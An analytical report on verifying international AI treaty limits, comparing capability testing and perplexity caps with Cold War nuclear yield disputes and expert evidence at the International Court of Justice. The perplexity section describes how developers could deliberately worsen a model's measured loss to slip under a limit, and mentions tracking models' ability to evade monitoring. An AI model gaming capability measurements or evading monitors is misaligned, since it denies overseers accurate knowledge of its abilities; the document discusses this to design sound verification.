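Experts can show that a model has an ability by getting the model to use it. During OpenAI's tests, Astra found and exploited two previously unknown software vulnerabilities. It could not have memorised them, and the software's maintainers can check that they exist. Expert testers also found that Astra, without its safeguards, could break into hardened web browsers. OpenAI concluded that the model met the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, the company's own policy on dangerous abilities. It then released the model with stronger safeguards.

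Anthropic had less evidence when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The company had not established that the model had crossed its threshold for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, but it could no longer rule this out, so it applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution.

A company can treat these two findings alike, because the consequences of being too cautious fall on the company itself, but governments would find that harder. If experts report that State B's model can help a novice make a weapon, and State B did not declare it, they have nearly said that State B broke the treaty. If they report only that they could not rule out this ability, they have described the limits of their test. State B's rival would be tempted to present the weaker finding as proof of a violation, and State B to present it as an acquittal.

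Failed attempts can never completely rule out an ability. If a model fails a task in all of 100 attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as about 3 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. At that rate, a user who could make 1,000 attempts might succeed 30 times. Testers would need about 3,000 straight failures to bring the upper bound down to 0.1 per cent. Even that figure would apply only to the prompts and tools they used, and the ARC-AGI-3 results show how much better a model may do with different ones.

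Biology also makes it harder to show that a model has crossed the limit. OpenAI could let Astra attack real software in a controlled setting, but no panel would let a volunteer finish building a biological weapon. The panel would use harmless substitute tasks instead, and State B could always argue that the real work is more difficult. Experts are therefore less likely to establish whether a model has the disputed ability in disputes like State B's than in disputes over hacking.

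### Could one number replace the tests?

In November 2026, OpenAI proposed a measure that would avoid many of these problems. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that developers should compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. He published OpenAI's own figures even though they help competitors see where the company stands. Eight days later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, called for shared limits on how capable AI may become relative to people in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, and suggested perplexity as the measure. They did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it, as Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

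To calculate perplexity, testers give the model a text it has not seen and record the probability it assigned to each token that actually came next:

loss = −(1/N) × the sum of log(probability of each correct token)

perplexity = e^loss

N is the number of tokens. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were always guessing among four equally likely options. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit would forbid models with a perplexity below a certain value.

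Testers measure perplexity after pre-training, before the model has learned to refuse requests or use tools. They don't need a human baseline or anyone to mark essays. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, observes that the measure has held up well while many benchmarks have become obsolete. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR employee who prefers it to compute alone because much of the recent acceleration in AI research seems to come from using computing more efficiently. Better algorithms weaken a compute threshold, but if they improve pre-training, they show up in perplexity.

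Comparing models from different companies is harder, because companies divide text into tokens differently. Two models might predict the same passage equally well, each with log probabilities that add up to −500. If one company's software splits the passage into 250 tokens and the other's into 200, the losses are 2.0 and 2.5, and the perplexities 7.4 and 12.2. A limit at 10 would ban one model and allow the other. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would fix this example. Differences in training data would still affect the comparison, since a model trained mostly on code will predict novels badly. Pachocki acknowledges that comparison between companies is difficult, but Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could fairly easily build a shared set of texts.

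Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, raised more serious objections on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own curve and praised loss as a research tool, but found three drawbacks to basing a limit on it. The most important is that loss does not reflect what a model gains from reinforcement learning.

凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese report on his article, reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's combined measure of ability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 and would reach a limit sooner, yet it scores 137 against o3's 149. Mowshowitz draws much the same conclusion from OpenAI's own graph, which shows little difference in pre-training between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. However, OpenAI changed its tokenizer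 in between, which may have distorted the comparison. A perplexity limit might have stopped very little over those years.

Kaplan also argues that developers could make their models' loss look worse while giving up almost nothing. Larsen and his co-authors give the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It would assign zero probability to any Z in the test, so its perplexity would be infinite even if it were extremely capable. A developer could also do this more subtly. If a model gave one token in every thousand a probability of e^−1000, its average loss would rise by about 1 and its perplexity would nearly triple, but most users would never notice.

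Larsen and colleagues would have auditors read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model a little further to recover an ability its developer had hidden. They expect auditors to catch blatant cheating, but ask whether it would count as cheating if a company changed how it splits text into tokens or trained its model to predict several tokens at once. A company might do either for good technical reasons. Experts could describe the change accurately and still not know whether it broke the rule, as happened with State A's failed training run.

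Kaplan's remaining concern is that companies under such a limit would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk that models will stop acting as people intend. 凤凰网科技 reports that Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement learning exercises contributed to some recent incidents. Larsen and his co-authors think it plausible that later training alone could turn existing pre-trained models into superhuman AI researchers. They also fear that companies would accumulate better pre-training methods without using them, then advance very quickly once somebody relaxed or broke the limit. They still support the proposal as a standard that companies could start with and amend.

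Kaplan would track other things alongside loss, including a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research. This seems right, but it would require the capability evaluations that perplexity was supposed to avoid. Perplexity would be of little direct use in State B's case. Pachocki himself lists its distance from practical evaluations as a weakness, and nobody can tell from a model's loss whether it could guide a novice through growing a virus. A treaty could more safely use perplexity to decide which models experts must test, because an error would then subject State B to an inspection rather than a finding that it had violated the treaty.

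### Making the claim decidable

State B and its rival would be most likely to accept a finding if they agreed on the test before either knew how the model would do. An annex could specify the tools, the reasoning effort, the number of attempts, the people in the comparison group and the score that counts as "substantial help". It should also require testers to record every change they make. Developers now adjust one another's tests quite freely. In its Astra announcement, OpenAI reported Claude models' scores on a modified version of one benchmark, and on another it rejected the modified tasks and grading that Anthropic had used. OpenAI disclosed both choices in footnotes, and they may well be reasonable, but a government that had lost a case by two points would not accept them as such. Figures may also change after publication. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin,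 2026) reports that five metrics changed after Astra's launch.

Developers can train their systems for a fixed test. The article on 53AI describes a test in which AI systems had to reproduce the results of published papers, and scores rose from about 20 per cent to near the maximum in fifteen months. To deal with this, the parties could keep the procedure fixed but use new, secret questions for each case. OpenAI's use of recent software flaws is a good model. Biologists would have to write new tasks by hand, and they would need to be monitored, since a list of good questions about building a biological weapon is itself dangerous.

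Several teams should then run the test separately. They could qualify beforehand by testing a model with a known hidden ability, much as chemical laboratories take proficiency tests on prepared samples. If the teams disagree about State B's model, their scores should not be averaged. The two runs of Opus 5 scored 30.16 and 99.95 per cent, and their average of about 65 describes neither. When one team gets the model to perform a task and four do not, the most likely explanation may be that the successful team was better at elicitation. The others should repeat its method exactly. If they succeed, the model has the ability, and if they fail, the panel should look for leaked answers or a marking error.

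Some results will still fall too close to the limit for experts to say whether a model has crossed it. If the annex sets the limit at 80 per cent and State B's model solves 76 of 100 tasks, the margin of error gives a range of about 68 to 84 per cent. With 1,000 similar tasks and the same success rate, the range would be about 73 to 79 per cent, and the panel could report a result below the limit. Scores that combine many tests also have margins of error. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts Google's Gemini 3 Pro at 154 on one such index, with a range from 151.5 to 158.4, so experts could not say with confidence whether that model was above a limit of 155.

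More testing will not always help, particularly when the doubt is about how well the test reflects work in a real laboratory. The treaty should therefore let the panel report that the result is inconclusive, and set in advance how long further testing may last and what State B may do with the model in the meantime. The parties might agree, for example, that State B keeps the model off public services for sixty days while a new team tests it again. They would also have to settle who bears the risk if that team cannot decide either.

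## How did nuclear rivals settle a dispute over a measured limit?

The United States and the Soviet Union argued for more than a decade over measurements that fell close to a treaty limit. In July 1974 Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which capped the yield of underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, roughly ten times that of the Hiroshima bomb. Each side then had to estimate the size of the other's underground explosions, usually from thousands of kilometres away.

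Seismology had little to do with the choice of a 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) reports that the head of the US arms control agency recommended 75 kilotons and Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow, but the defense secretary would accept nothing below 150. Distant seismometers could have monitored a limit at any of these levels.

### From ground motion to kilotons

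An underground explosion sends out P waves, which squeeze and stretch the rock as they pass and reach distant seismometers first. Seismologists convert the recording into a magnitude:

magnitude = log(amplitude ÷ period) + distance correction

The amplitude is the largest ground movement in the first few seconds, in nanometres, and the period is the length of that wave cycle in seconds. Logarithms here are to base 10. Seismologists average the results from many stations and then convert the magnitude into a yield in kilotons:

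magnitude = a + b × log(yield) + site correction

This equation appears in the Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study by an agency that advised the US Congress. The government kept its values of a and b for P waves secret. The study does give a full formula for Lg waves, which travel through the Earth's crust, for explosions in water-saturated rock like that at the Nevada test site:

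Lg magnitude = 3.943 + 1.124 × log(yield) − 0.0829 × (log(yield))²

This formula gives a magnitude of 6.00 for a 150-kiloton explosion and 6.22 for a 300-kiloton one. Doubling the yield raises the magnitude by only 0.22, so a small error in the measured magnitude causes a large error in the estimated yield.

The Americans had derived their P-wave constants from their own tests in Nevada and French tests in the Sahara. The rock deep under Nevada is unusually hot and absorbs much of a P wave's energy. The rock under the main Soviet site, in eastern Kazakhstan, is old and cold and transmits the waves well. The same bomb therefore produces a larger magnitude in Kazakhstan, and the site correction has to allow for the difference.

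Suppose seismometers record a P-wave magnitude of 6.05 from Kazakhstan. For illustration, let a be 4.0, since the Office of Technology Assessment equates magnitude 4.0 with about one kiloton in hard rock. Let b be 0.8, which is close to the slope of the Lg formula near 150 kilotons.

| Site correction | Estimated yield | Apparent result |
|---|---|---|
| None, as for a Nevada test | 365 kilotons | More than twice the limit |
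| 0.175 | 221 kilotons | 47 per cent over |
| 0.35 | 133 kilotons | 11 per cent under |

All three rows use the same recording. The Columbia University seismologist Lynn Sykes and his colleagues applied the largest correction, 0.35, to Soviet tests.

American officials had reason to expect this problem. In 1965 the United States exploded an 80-kiloton device called Long Shot on an Alaskan island. When seismologists put its magnitude into the Nevada formula, they got 300 kilotons.

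### Scatter and bias

In the 1970s and 1980s, officials usually described American estimates of Soviet yields as accurate to within a factor of two. This meant that if the Soviets set off many explosions of exactly 150 kilotons, 95 per cent of the estimates would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons.

That range combined two kinds of error. Random error differs from one test to the next, so it tends to cancel out when many tests are averaged. Systematic error, or bias, pushes every estimate in the same direction, so averaging does not remove it. Using the wrong site correction would bias the estimate for every test in Kazakhstan.

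In 1987 a Defense Department official told the Senate that a Soviet test estimated at 150 kilotons might have been as large as 300. The Office of Technology Assessment considered this misleading. It put the chance of a 300-kiloton explosion registering as 150 or less at under 1 in 40, and the chance of this happening three times in a row at about 1 in 64,000. A country planning to cheat could not count on such a low reading, and measurement error might instead make its 300-kiloton test look like 600.

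These odds are somewhat too reassuring because they treat the whole factor of two as random error. According to the same study, most of the uncertainty about Soviet tests near the limit came from the site correction, which nobody had checked against explosions of known size in Kazakhstan. If the Americans had subtracted too much, the same error would have made all three tests look too small. Sceptics of the treaty were right that the unchecked correction mattered, although they tended to describe the problem as a general weakness of seismology.

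Random error can also make a compliant state appear to break the limit. If a state conducted twenty tests at exactly the 150-kiloton limit, there would be a 92 per cent chance of at least one estimate of 225 kilotons or more. The Office of Technology Assessment therefore recommended judging compliance by the whole pattern of tests. With a site correction below 0.35, about ten of more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974 appeared to exceed the limit, and the same method put about as many American tests over it.

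The two governments had allowed for a different source of error, the difficulty of predicting how powerful a new weapon would be. They agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations, though either side could ask for consultations about them. This let them discuss a small excess without an accusation. However, the understanding did not define "slight" or provide a way to tell whether an explosion had exceeded the limit or had only been overestimated.

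### The charge of a "likely violation"

Both countries began observing the limit in 1976, although neither had ratified the treaty. The US Air Force office that monitored nuclear tests soon reported Soviet yields well above 150 kilotons, and President Carter's administration complained privately to Moscow, which rejected the charge. In 1977 the office's scientific advisers agreed unanimously that its estimates needed a site correction. According to van der Vink and Paine, the advisers recommended a correction about half as large as the data suggested, to be fairly sure of not underestimating the yield of a Soviet test.

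High estimates were a reasonable precaution for military planners, who would rather overestimate an opponent's weapons than underestimate them. But the government used the same numbers to judge compliance, and they were a poor basis for an accusation because they made legal tests near the limit look illegal. During the 1980s the Reagan administration repeatedly told Congress that the Soviet Union had committed a "likely violation" of the treaty.

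Supporters of that charge were suspicious of the correction. *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* (1984), a paper from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute, argued that the Carter White House had looked for a scientific reason to doubt awkward results. According to the paper, the 1977 change halved the estimates, and within a year the Soviets had nearly doubled the size of their tests.

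The paper's best argument compared tests at the same site, so it did not depend on the site correction. The rock there affected the seismic waves from every test in the same way, which let seismologists compare the tests with one another accurately. The later tests were about twice as large as those of 1976 to 1978. If the earlier tests had been near the 150-kiloton limit, the later ones were near 300 kilotons. The later tests could have been legal only if the earlier ones had been below 75 kilotons, and the Heritage Foundation did not believe that Moscow would have used only half its allowance for almost three years.

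The comparison was sound, but it could establish only the ratio between the tests' yields. To conclude that the Soviets had violated the treaty, the paper had to assume that they had been testing at the limit from the start. The Office of Technology Assessment offered other explanations for the rise in yields. Tests in Kazakhstan had followed a similar pattern in the two years before the treaty, and the Soviets might later have moved their larger tests there from their Arctic site. Neither side could show from the seismic record why the yields had risen.

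Many seismologists thought the absolute yields were consistent with the limit. In *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, Evernden and Marsh (1987) attributed the accusations to a failure to account properly for the geology of the two test sites. Sykes and his colleagues used P waves and the correction of 0.35 to estimate the yields of the six largest explosions in eastern Kazakhstan between 1976 and 1986. The estimates ranged from 140 to 176 kilotons and averaged 153.

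They had chosen 0.35 to make the P waves agree with surface waves, which travel near the surface and largely avoid the hot rock under Nevada, so the agreement between the two kinds of wave is not independent confirmation. However, separate evidence supported a large correction, including measurements of the heat flowing out of the ground in the western United States.

Perhaps the most telling support for the scientists came from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons and had no obvious motive to excuse the Soviets. Its statistical studies found that the Soviets were observing some limit in their tests, and that the best estimate of that limit was consistent with 150 kilotons. A Livermore official presented this conclusion to the Senate on 26 February 1987. Twelve days later, the president again reported a likely violation to Congress.

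In June 1988, the director of the US arms control agency defended the charge by saying that the United States considered a Soviet violation likely because it could not verify compliance beyond reasonable doubt. But a measurement too imprecise to establish compliance cannot establish a violation either.

Gregory van der Vink and Christopher Paine believe that officials exaggerated the uncertainty to delay a complete ban on nuclear testing. Both men had a stake in the argument. Van der Vink had directed the Office of Technology Assessment's study, and Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that had set up its own seismic stations near the Soviet test site. But they can also cite Frank Gaffney, an opponent of the ban. He wrote in 1988, just after leaving a senior Pentagon post, that some officials welcomed time spent on monitoring methods that would be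 useless for a complete ban.

### Measuring each other's explosions

The treaty contained a partial remedy. Once it was ratified, each government would give the other the yields of two past tests from every geologically distinct testing area. Seismologists could have used those yields to calculate the site correction directly. But the United States did not ratify the treaty, partly because senators doubted that compliance could be verified, so this information, which might have reduced their doubts, did not arrive until June 1988.

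Even an early exchange might not have persuaded the sceptics. The Heritage Foundation pointed out that a government testing above the limit could report false yields, which would make all its other tests look smaller. It supported an American proposal to measure Soviet explosions at the test site.

The Reagan administration preferred a method called CORRTEX. Engineers drilled a hole about ten metres from the bomb and lowered an electrical cable into it. The explosion's shock wave crushed the cable from the bottom up, and instruments on the surface recorded how quickly it shortened. A larger explosion drives a faster shock wave, so engineers could calculate the yield if they knew the properties of the rock.

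The administration expected CORRTEX to be accurate within a factor of 1.3. The method depended on careful preparation, because an error of one metre in the distance between the bomb and the cable could change the yield estimate by about 50 kilotons. The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that seismometers would do about as well once calibrated for the Soviet site. It also noted that American officials had accepted a factor of two in 1974 and began to demand 1.3 only when CORRTEX was expected to achieve it.

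In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union each let the other's scientists measure one of its nuclear tests. Soviet scientists came to Nevada in August, and Americans went to Kazakhstan in September. Both teams used cables in the ground as well as seismometers, so they could check the seismic estimate of each test's yield against an independent measurement.

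The Nevada result was awkward for the United States. The Washington Post reported CORRTEX readings of about 155 and 163 kilotons, both over the 150-kiloton limit, while the Soviet news agency TASS reported 140 from distant Soviet seismometers. The chief American negotiator insisted that the yield was clearly below 150. He may well have been right, since all three figures were compatible with a legal test after allowing for measurement error of a factor of 1.3, an allowance that Soviet tests also deserved.

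The experiment also gave the negotiators a practical model for new rules. The protocol they completed in 1990 allowed each country to measure on site any test the other planned with a yield above 50 kilotons, and to use seismic stations on the other's territory. In September the US Senate approved ratification unanimously. Earlier that year, the Bush administration had stopped alleging a "likely violation" and reported only that "past evidence suggested" some Soviet tests had exceeded the limit.

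This settled how to measure future tests much better than it settled what had happened in the past. The administration never withdrew the old charge outright. It also refused to publish the yield of the Soviet test in the experiment, so outside scientists could not check the correction. Van der Vink and Paine report that Moscow had permitted publication, although the American ambassador denied that the two sides had agreed to it.

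In 1989, Soviet scientists published the yields of many earlier explosions. A Norwegian station had recorded seismic waves known as Lg waves from four of the more recent ones, and the yields estimated from those recordings matched the published figures within a factor of 1.3. The match supported the seismic method, but the sample was small and the published yields came from the accused party.

The new rules were hardly used in the Soviet Union, which carried out its last nuclear explosion in October 1990, before the treaty formally entered into force that December. The experiment may have mattered most because it let both governments drop a dispute they no longer wanted.

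### Two disputes that calibration could not settle

In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union disagreed over how many inspections a complete test ban should allow. Seismometers could not always distinguish a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted to visit the sites of some unexplained events. They asked for seven inspections a year and the Soviets offered three. Neither side gave way, and the treaty they signed that August did not ban underground tests.

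No experiment could have shown that five inspections was the right number. Scientists could estimate how many unexplained events would occur each year and how likely a given number of inspections was to expose a secret test, but not decide how much risk of an undetected test the Americans should accept or how many foreign inspectors the Soviets should admit. A modest chance of being caught may deter a cheat, as the Office of Technology Assessment observes, while the other side may want near certainty before it feels safe. Three inspections might therefore have been enough to deter cheating, even if seven would have been too few to reassure the other side.

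The other dispute is over a US claim, made in February 2026, that China conducted a nuclear test on 22 June 2020 at Lop Nur, its test site in the far west. China denied it. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization, which runs a worldwide monitoring network, reported that it had recorded two very small seismic events that day, 12 seconds apart. Both were far below the level of about 500 tonnes of TNT at which it can identify a nuclear explosion, so it could not determine their cause with confidence.

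Both sides could accept those recordings and still disagree. In Kazakhstan the argument was about the size of a known nuclear explosion, whereas at Lop Nur it is about whether a nuclear explosion happened at all. Chemical explosions and small earthquakes can produce signals similar to those of a nuclear test. A state can also muffle a test by setting it off in a large underground cavity, which in American experiments made the low-frequency waves about 70 times weaker. The Office of Technology Assessment calculated that a one-kiloton test muffled this way would have the same seismic magnitude as about 15 tons of ordinary explosives. It counted hundreds of chemical blasts of that size every month in the United States and the Soviet Union.

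A site correction for Lop Nur would improve estimates of an explosion's size but would not reveal what caused two faint tremors. More stations nearby might help identify the causes of future tremors. An inspection soon after these two might have helped explain them, but the treaty that provides for inspections is not in force, and neither the United States nor China has ratified it.

### Setting a limit that instruments can support

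Joint calibration works when both sides agree that an event took place and are making the same error in measuring it. An AI treaty could use the method to replace a guessed conversion factor, such as the chip utilisation in State A's case, by having both governments measure a training run of known size. Unlike the rock under Kazakhstan, training software changes every few months, so they would need to repeat the exercise more often than the nuclear powers did.

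The trial should come before the limit takes effect, or at least before the first accusation. The nuclear powers agreed to exchange data only after ratification, so they spent years arguing over whether to ratify without that data. Negotiators should also agree in advance how large an error they will tolerate, so that neither government can raise its demands when a better instrument appears or when it begins to suspect the other.

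The parties would also need to know the smallest violation that their instruments can identify, which is usually larger than the smallest one they can detect. If the limit is below that level, as a total ban on testing always will be, some accusations will remain unresolved however well both sides calibrate their equipment. The parties might still want such a limit, because catching only the larger violations may be better than having no rule. But they should provide for inspections or other evidence from the start.

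## Should experts in an international court be chosen by the parties or the judges?

In the dispute over Soviet nuclear tests, each government relied on its own scientists, and no court had to choose between them. An AI treaty might let State A's rival take its complaint to court. Few judges could assess a training log by themselves, so someone would have to choose experts to help them. The International Court of Justice, which hears disputes between states, has used experts chosen in several ways since the 1940s, with mixed results.

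### How the two procedures work

A party-appointed expert works for one side of a dispute, while a tribunal-appointed expert works for the court, panel or arbitrators. At the International Court, the procedures for the two kinds of expert differ at almost every step.

| Step | Party-appointed expert | Court-appointed expert |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints | Each government picks its own | The judges, after hearing both governments |
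| Who pays | The government that calls the expert | The Court, from its own funds |
| Who writes the questions | Each government and its lawyers | The judges |
| Who tests the answers | The other side's lawyers cross-examine, and judges may ask questions | Both governments comment on the report and may get to question its author |
| What the judges do | Weigh the rival accounts and make their own findings | Accept, adapt or reject the report |

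Neither kind of opinion binds the judges, although some treaties do make an expert's decision binding.

Article 50 of the Court's Statute, the treaty that governs its work, allows the Court to appoint experts. Abdulqawi Yusuf, then the Court's president, counted only four occasions in more than seventy years when it had done so, two of them in the same case (*Le recours à des experts désignés par la Cour*, 2018).

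### Scientists speaking as lawyers

Argentina complained to the International Court of Justice that a Uruguayan pulp mill was polluting the river on their border, in breach of a 1975 treaty. Both governments submitted a vast amount of scientific material and put some of their scientists on their legal teams. These scientists could not be cross-examined, because lawyers address the Court but do not testify. In its 2010 *Pulp Mills* judgment, the Court wrote that it would have found them more useful as expert witnesses, whom the other side and the Court could have questioned.

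Uruguay wanted the judges to give special weight to studies for the International Finance Corporation, a lender to the project, and to treat reports by hired experts with caution. Argentina wanted them to consider how careful and complete each report was, and how independent its author was. The judges declined to say in general which reports deserved more weight, and made their own findings from the material they had. They held that Uruguay should have informed Argentina and negotiated before authorising the mill, but that it had not broken its duties to protect the river.

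Two judges refused to join the finding on pollution, but they did not side with Argentina either. Their *Joint Dissenting Opinion of Judges Al-Khasawneh and Simma* (2010) argued that the Court could not work out on its own whether a two- or three-dimensional model suited the river, or how phosphorus might lead to an algal bloom. They wrote that the Court should have made the parties call their scientists as witnesses or appointed its own experts, but instead it required Argentina to prove claims that the Court could not fully understand. A judge who cannot follow the evidence is likely to find the case unproven, which is a serious problem for any accuser.

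Judge Yusuf, who also sat in the case, wanted the Court to appoint experts. He wrote in *Declaration of Judge Yusuf* that this would have made the parties more confident in the Court's technical assessment. Judge Keith, a member of the majority, thought outside experts less necessary because the two sides' scientific evidence did not conflict in ways that mattered.

### Experts under cross-examination

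After *Pulp Mills*, the Court began asking governments before hearings to call as witnesses the experts they had cited. It did this in *Whaling in the Antarctic*, where Australia argued that Japan was misusing a treaty exception for killing whales "for purposes of scientific research". Yusuf recounts that the two sides' experts agreed that lethal methods could have a place in research, but did not necessarily agree on when scientists should use them. The judges noted this agreement, decided for themselves what the treaty's phrase meant, and ruled against Japan in 2014.

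Some judges thought the phrase raised a question of science or fact, and that the Court should have appointed its own experts to answer it. The majority's approach is easier to defend if the experts' job is to explain how scientists work and the judges' job is to decide what the treaty allows. A court could divide the work the same way in the dispute over State A's failed attempt.

Party-appointed experts have two main advantages. They often know the facts best. For example, the engineers who built State A's training software could explain a log entry that would puzzle an outsider. The opposing party also has a strong reason to look for mistakes in their evidence. The Court treats evidence prepared for a case with caution, but it pays particular attention to reliable evidence that harms the side presenting it. If State A's engineer conceded under questioning that someone had edited the log,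 the judges would probably believe the engineer.

When the parties choose the experts, no sensible government calls one who is likely to undermine its case, so the judges hear from two people selected for their views. Cross-examination can show the judges why the experts disagree, but they may still be unable to tell which expert is right.

### Experts chosen by the judges

The Court's own experts were most successful when it asked them a narrow question. In 2015 the Court had interpreted an 1858 treaty as giving Costa Rica the land up to the right bank of the San Juan River, as far as the river's mouth. The judges did not know exactly what the coast there looked like, or whether a channel still separated it from the wetland behind, so they appointed two experts to inspect the site. Costa Rica commented on their report in June 2017, and the experts replied a week later, according to the document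 list for the International Court of Justice's *Maritime Delimitation in the Caribbean Sea and the Pacific Ocean*.

In the International Court of Justice's *Maritime Delimitation and Land Boundary* (2018), the experts found that the channel no longer existed. The judges accepted this and awarded the coast to Costa Rica. The finding could settle the point because the judges had already decided what the treaty meant, and because anyone who visited the coast could check whether the channel was still there.

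The Court's next experts had a much harder task. The Court had ruled in 2005 that Uganda had illegally sent troops into the Democratic Republic of the Congo and occupied the eastern district of Ituri. Congo eventually asked for more than $11 billion in compensation. In 2020 the Court proposed to appoint experts on deaths, property damage and lost natural resources. Uganda objected that the experts would be doing Congo's job of proving its claim. It then objected to three of the four candidates, but the Court appointed all four.

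The experts reported in December 2020 and answered the governments' written criticisms in March 2021. In April, lawyers for both governments questioned each expert at public hearings. This was tougher scrutiny than two judges, Al-Khasawneh and Simma, had thought the rules allowed. They wrote in 2010 that the parties could comment on such experts' reports but not cross-examine the experts.

The International Court of Justice's *Armed Activities on the Territory of the Congo* (2022) judgment treated the four experts' answers very differently.

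| Expert | Answer | What the judges did with it |
|---|---|---|
| Debarati Guha-Sapir, public health | Nearly 5 million more deaths than normal during the conflict | Set it aside, because it did not show which deaths Uganda had caused |
| Henrik Urdal, peace research | 14,663 civilians killed directly by the conflict | Used it with United Nations reports to estimate that Uganda owed compensation for 10,000 to 15,000 deaths |
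| Geoffrey Senogles, accounting | An assessment of property damage, and a rate of $30,000 per death | Learned nothing useful about property and rejected the rate |
| Michael Nest, conflict minerals | Natural resources worth $58.9 million | Found his method convincing overall and awarded $60 million |

The last two figures are close, although the judges allowed less than Nest had for timber, left out tin and tungsten, and took account of damage to wildlife. A case note, *The International Court of Justice's 2022 Reparations Judgment in DRC v Uganda*, credits his report with helping the Court to link the losses to Uganda's actions.

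Questioning revealed weaknesses in the death estimates. Guha-Sapir acknowledged that she could not attribute the extra deaths to a single cause. Urdal said that his figure was almost certainly too low and that nobody could calculate its margin of error.

The judges were partly responsible for Guha-Sapir's unhelpful answer. They had asked how many civilians died "due to the armed conflict", in which several armies and many rebel groups took part, but they needed to know how many deaths resulted from Uganda's unlawful acts. They had also told the experts to work from the case file and public documents. Uganda had objected that the file contained no evidence for experts to assess. Nest's work shows that this was an overstatement, but an independent expert can't do much with poor records.

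Court-appointed experts are especially useful when one government stays away. In the late 1940s, Britain sued Albania over mines that had damaged British warships in the Corfu Channel. Albania did not take part in the final stage, on compensation, so the Court appointed experts to assess Britain's figures. A state accused of breaking an AI treaty might also refuse to appear, and there would then be no opposing party in court to check the accuser's calculations.

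The same case shows how much influence such experts can have. At an earlier stage, three naval experts concluded that nobody could have laid the mines without Albania knowing, and the Court held Albania responsible. Judges may find it hard to reject a mistaken opinion from an expert they chose for being neutral. Both governments should therefore be able to question the Court's experts, with help from their own specialists.

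### Experts the parties never see

The Court has also privately consulted specialists, whom critics call "ghost experts". Al-Khasawneh and Simma quote Robert Jennings, a former president of the Court, who wrote that it had fairly often employed mapmakers, hydrographers, linguists and others to help it understand a case, usually without telling the parties. The Court's registrar, who runs its administration, described such people as temporary staff who gave internal scientific opinions under an oath of confidentiality.

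Yusuf rejects that name and says they are ordinary temporary officials who help the Court carry out its decisions and give individual judges information on request. They submit no reports, so the parties have nothing to comment on.

That is a fair answer to the complaint about hidden reports, but the parties may worry more about experts secretly influencing the judges. A mapmaker who plots a boundary that the judges have already chosen does little harm. But if a judge privately asks a temporary official whether State A's log looks forged, the reply could decide her vote, and State A would have no chance to correct it. Al-Khasawneh and Simma would excuse the practice only for scientific questions at the margins of a case, and whether a log is genuine would be a central question.

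### Bringing the experts together

Arbitrators, who are private judges appointed by the parties to a dispute, have developed ways to make rival experts more useful. Many follow the International Bar Association's rules of evidence, which allow experts to meet with each other and to be questioned together.

Before the hearing, the two sides' experts discuss the case at a joint meeting, usually without lawyers. They then write a statement of what they agree on, what they still dispute and why. In State A's case, the utilisation figure would probably be the only dispute left for the hearing.

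At the hearing, the parties' experts can sit side by side, answer the same questions and immediately challenge each other's answers. An expert is less likely to exaggerate in front of a colleague who would notice, and judges can ask both what evidence would change their minds. However, a confident speaker may do better than a more careful one, and a government may fear that its expert will concede too much. The method also works only if both sides have competent experts.

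World Trade Organization panels appoint their own experts and hold similar meetings with them. Al-Khasawneh and Simma regard this practice as a model for the Court.

### Is the log file authentic?

Suppose State A gives a court a training log that matches its declaration, and the rival government says that State A has edited it.

The judges should ask an expert whether the court's copy of the log matches the original, whether anyone has changed the original, and whether its entries fit the records of other machines. If they ask only whether the log is authentic, they could receive a truthful "yes" and learn very little, much as they did when they asked about deaths in the Congo. The court's copy might match the file on State A's computers even though someone had edited that file earlier. Or the developer might have set its software to record false figures, so that even an unedited file would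 be wrong.

State A's engineers would be best able to explain oddities, such as a jump in the recorded times that might look like tampering but come from a routine restart. The rival's expert would have the strongest motive to keep searching, but would probably have to work from whatever files State A chose to provide.

A court-appointed expert could go to the data centre and copy the files directly, along with related records such as those of the software that assigns work to the chips. State A might accept a visit from this expert more readily than one from its rival's, particularly if the court's expert promised confidentiality, as the experts in the Congo case did.

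The court should therefore appoint someone to collect and examine the files. Both governments' experts should be able to propose tests, criticise the draft report and help their lawyers question its author. An arbitration between Guyana and Suriname, which Al-Khasawneh and Simma cite with approval, combined an expert appointed by the tribunal with experts chosen by the parties. The tribunal appointed a hydrographer and told him which facts to examine. It let both states comment on his report, then relied on it alongside the evidence from their own experts.

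The experts might still disagree. Suppose two hours are missing from the log, and State A's expert blames a crash while the rival state's expert suspects that someone deleted the entries to hide further training. The judges could ask both experts how much computation the chips could have done in those two hours. At 40 per cent utilisation, State A's 4,096 chips would perform about 1.2 × 10²² operations. Adding them to the declared 9.6 × 10²³ would still leave the run below the limit of 10²⁴, so if the rest of the log is sound, the judges would not need to know why the entries are missing. A gap of seven hours could put the run over the limit, and the judges would then have to find out what caused it.

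## What has the World Trade Organization learned from consulting scientists?

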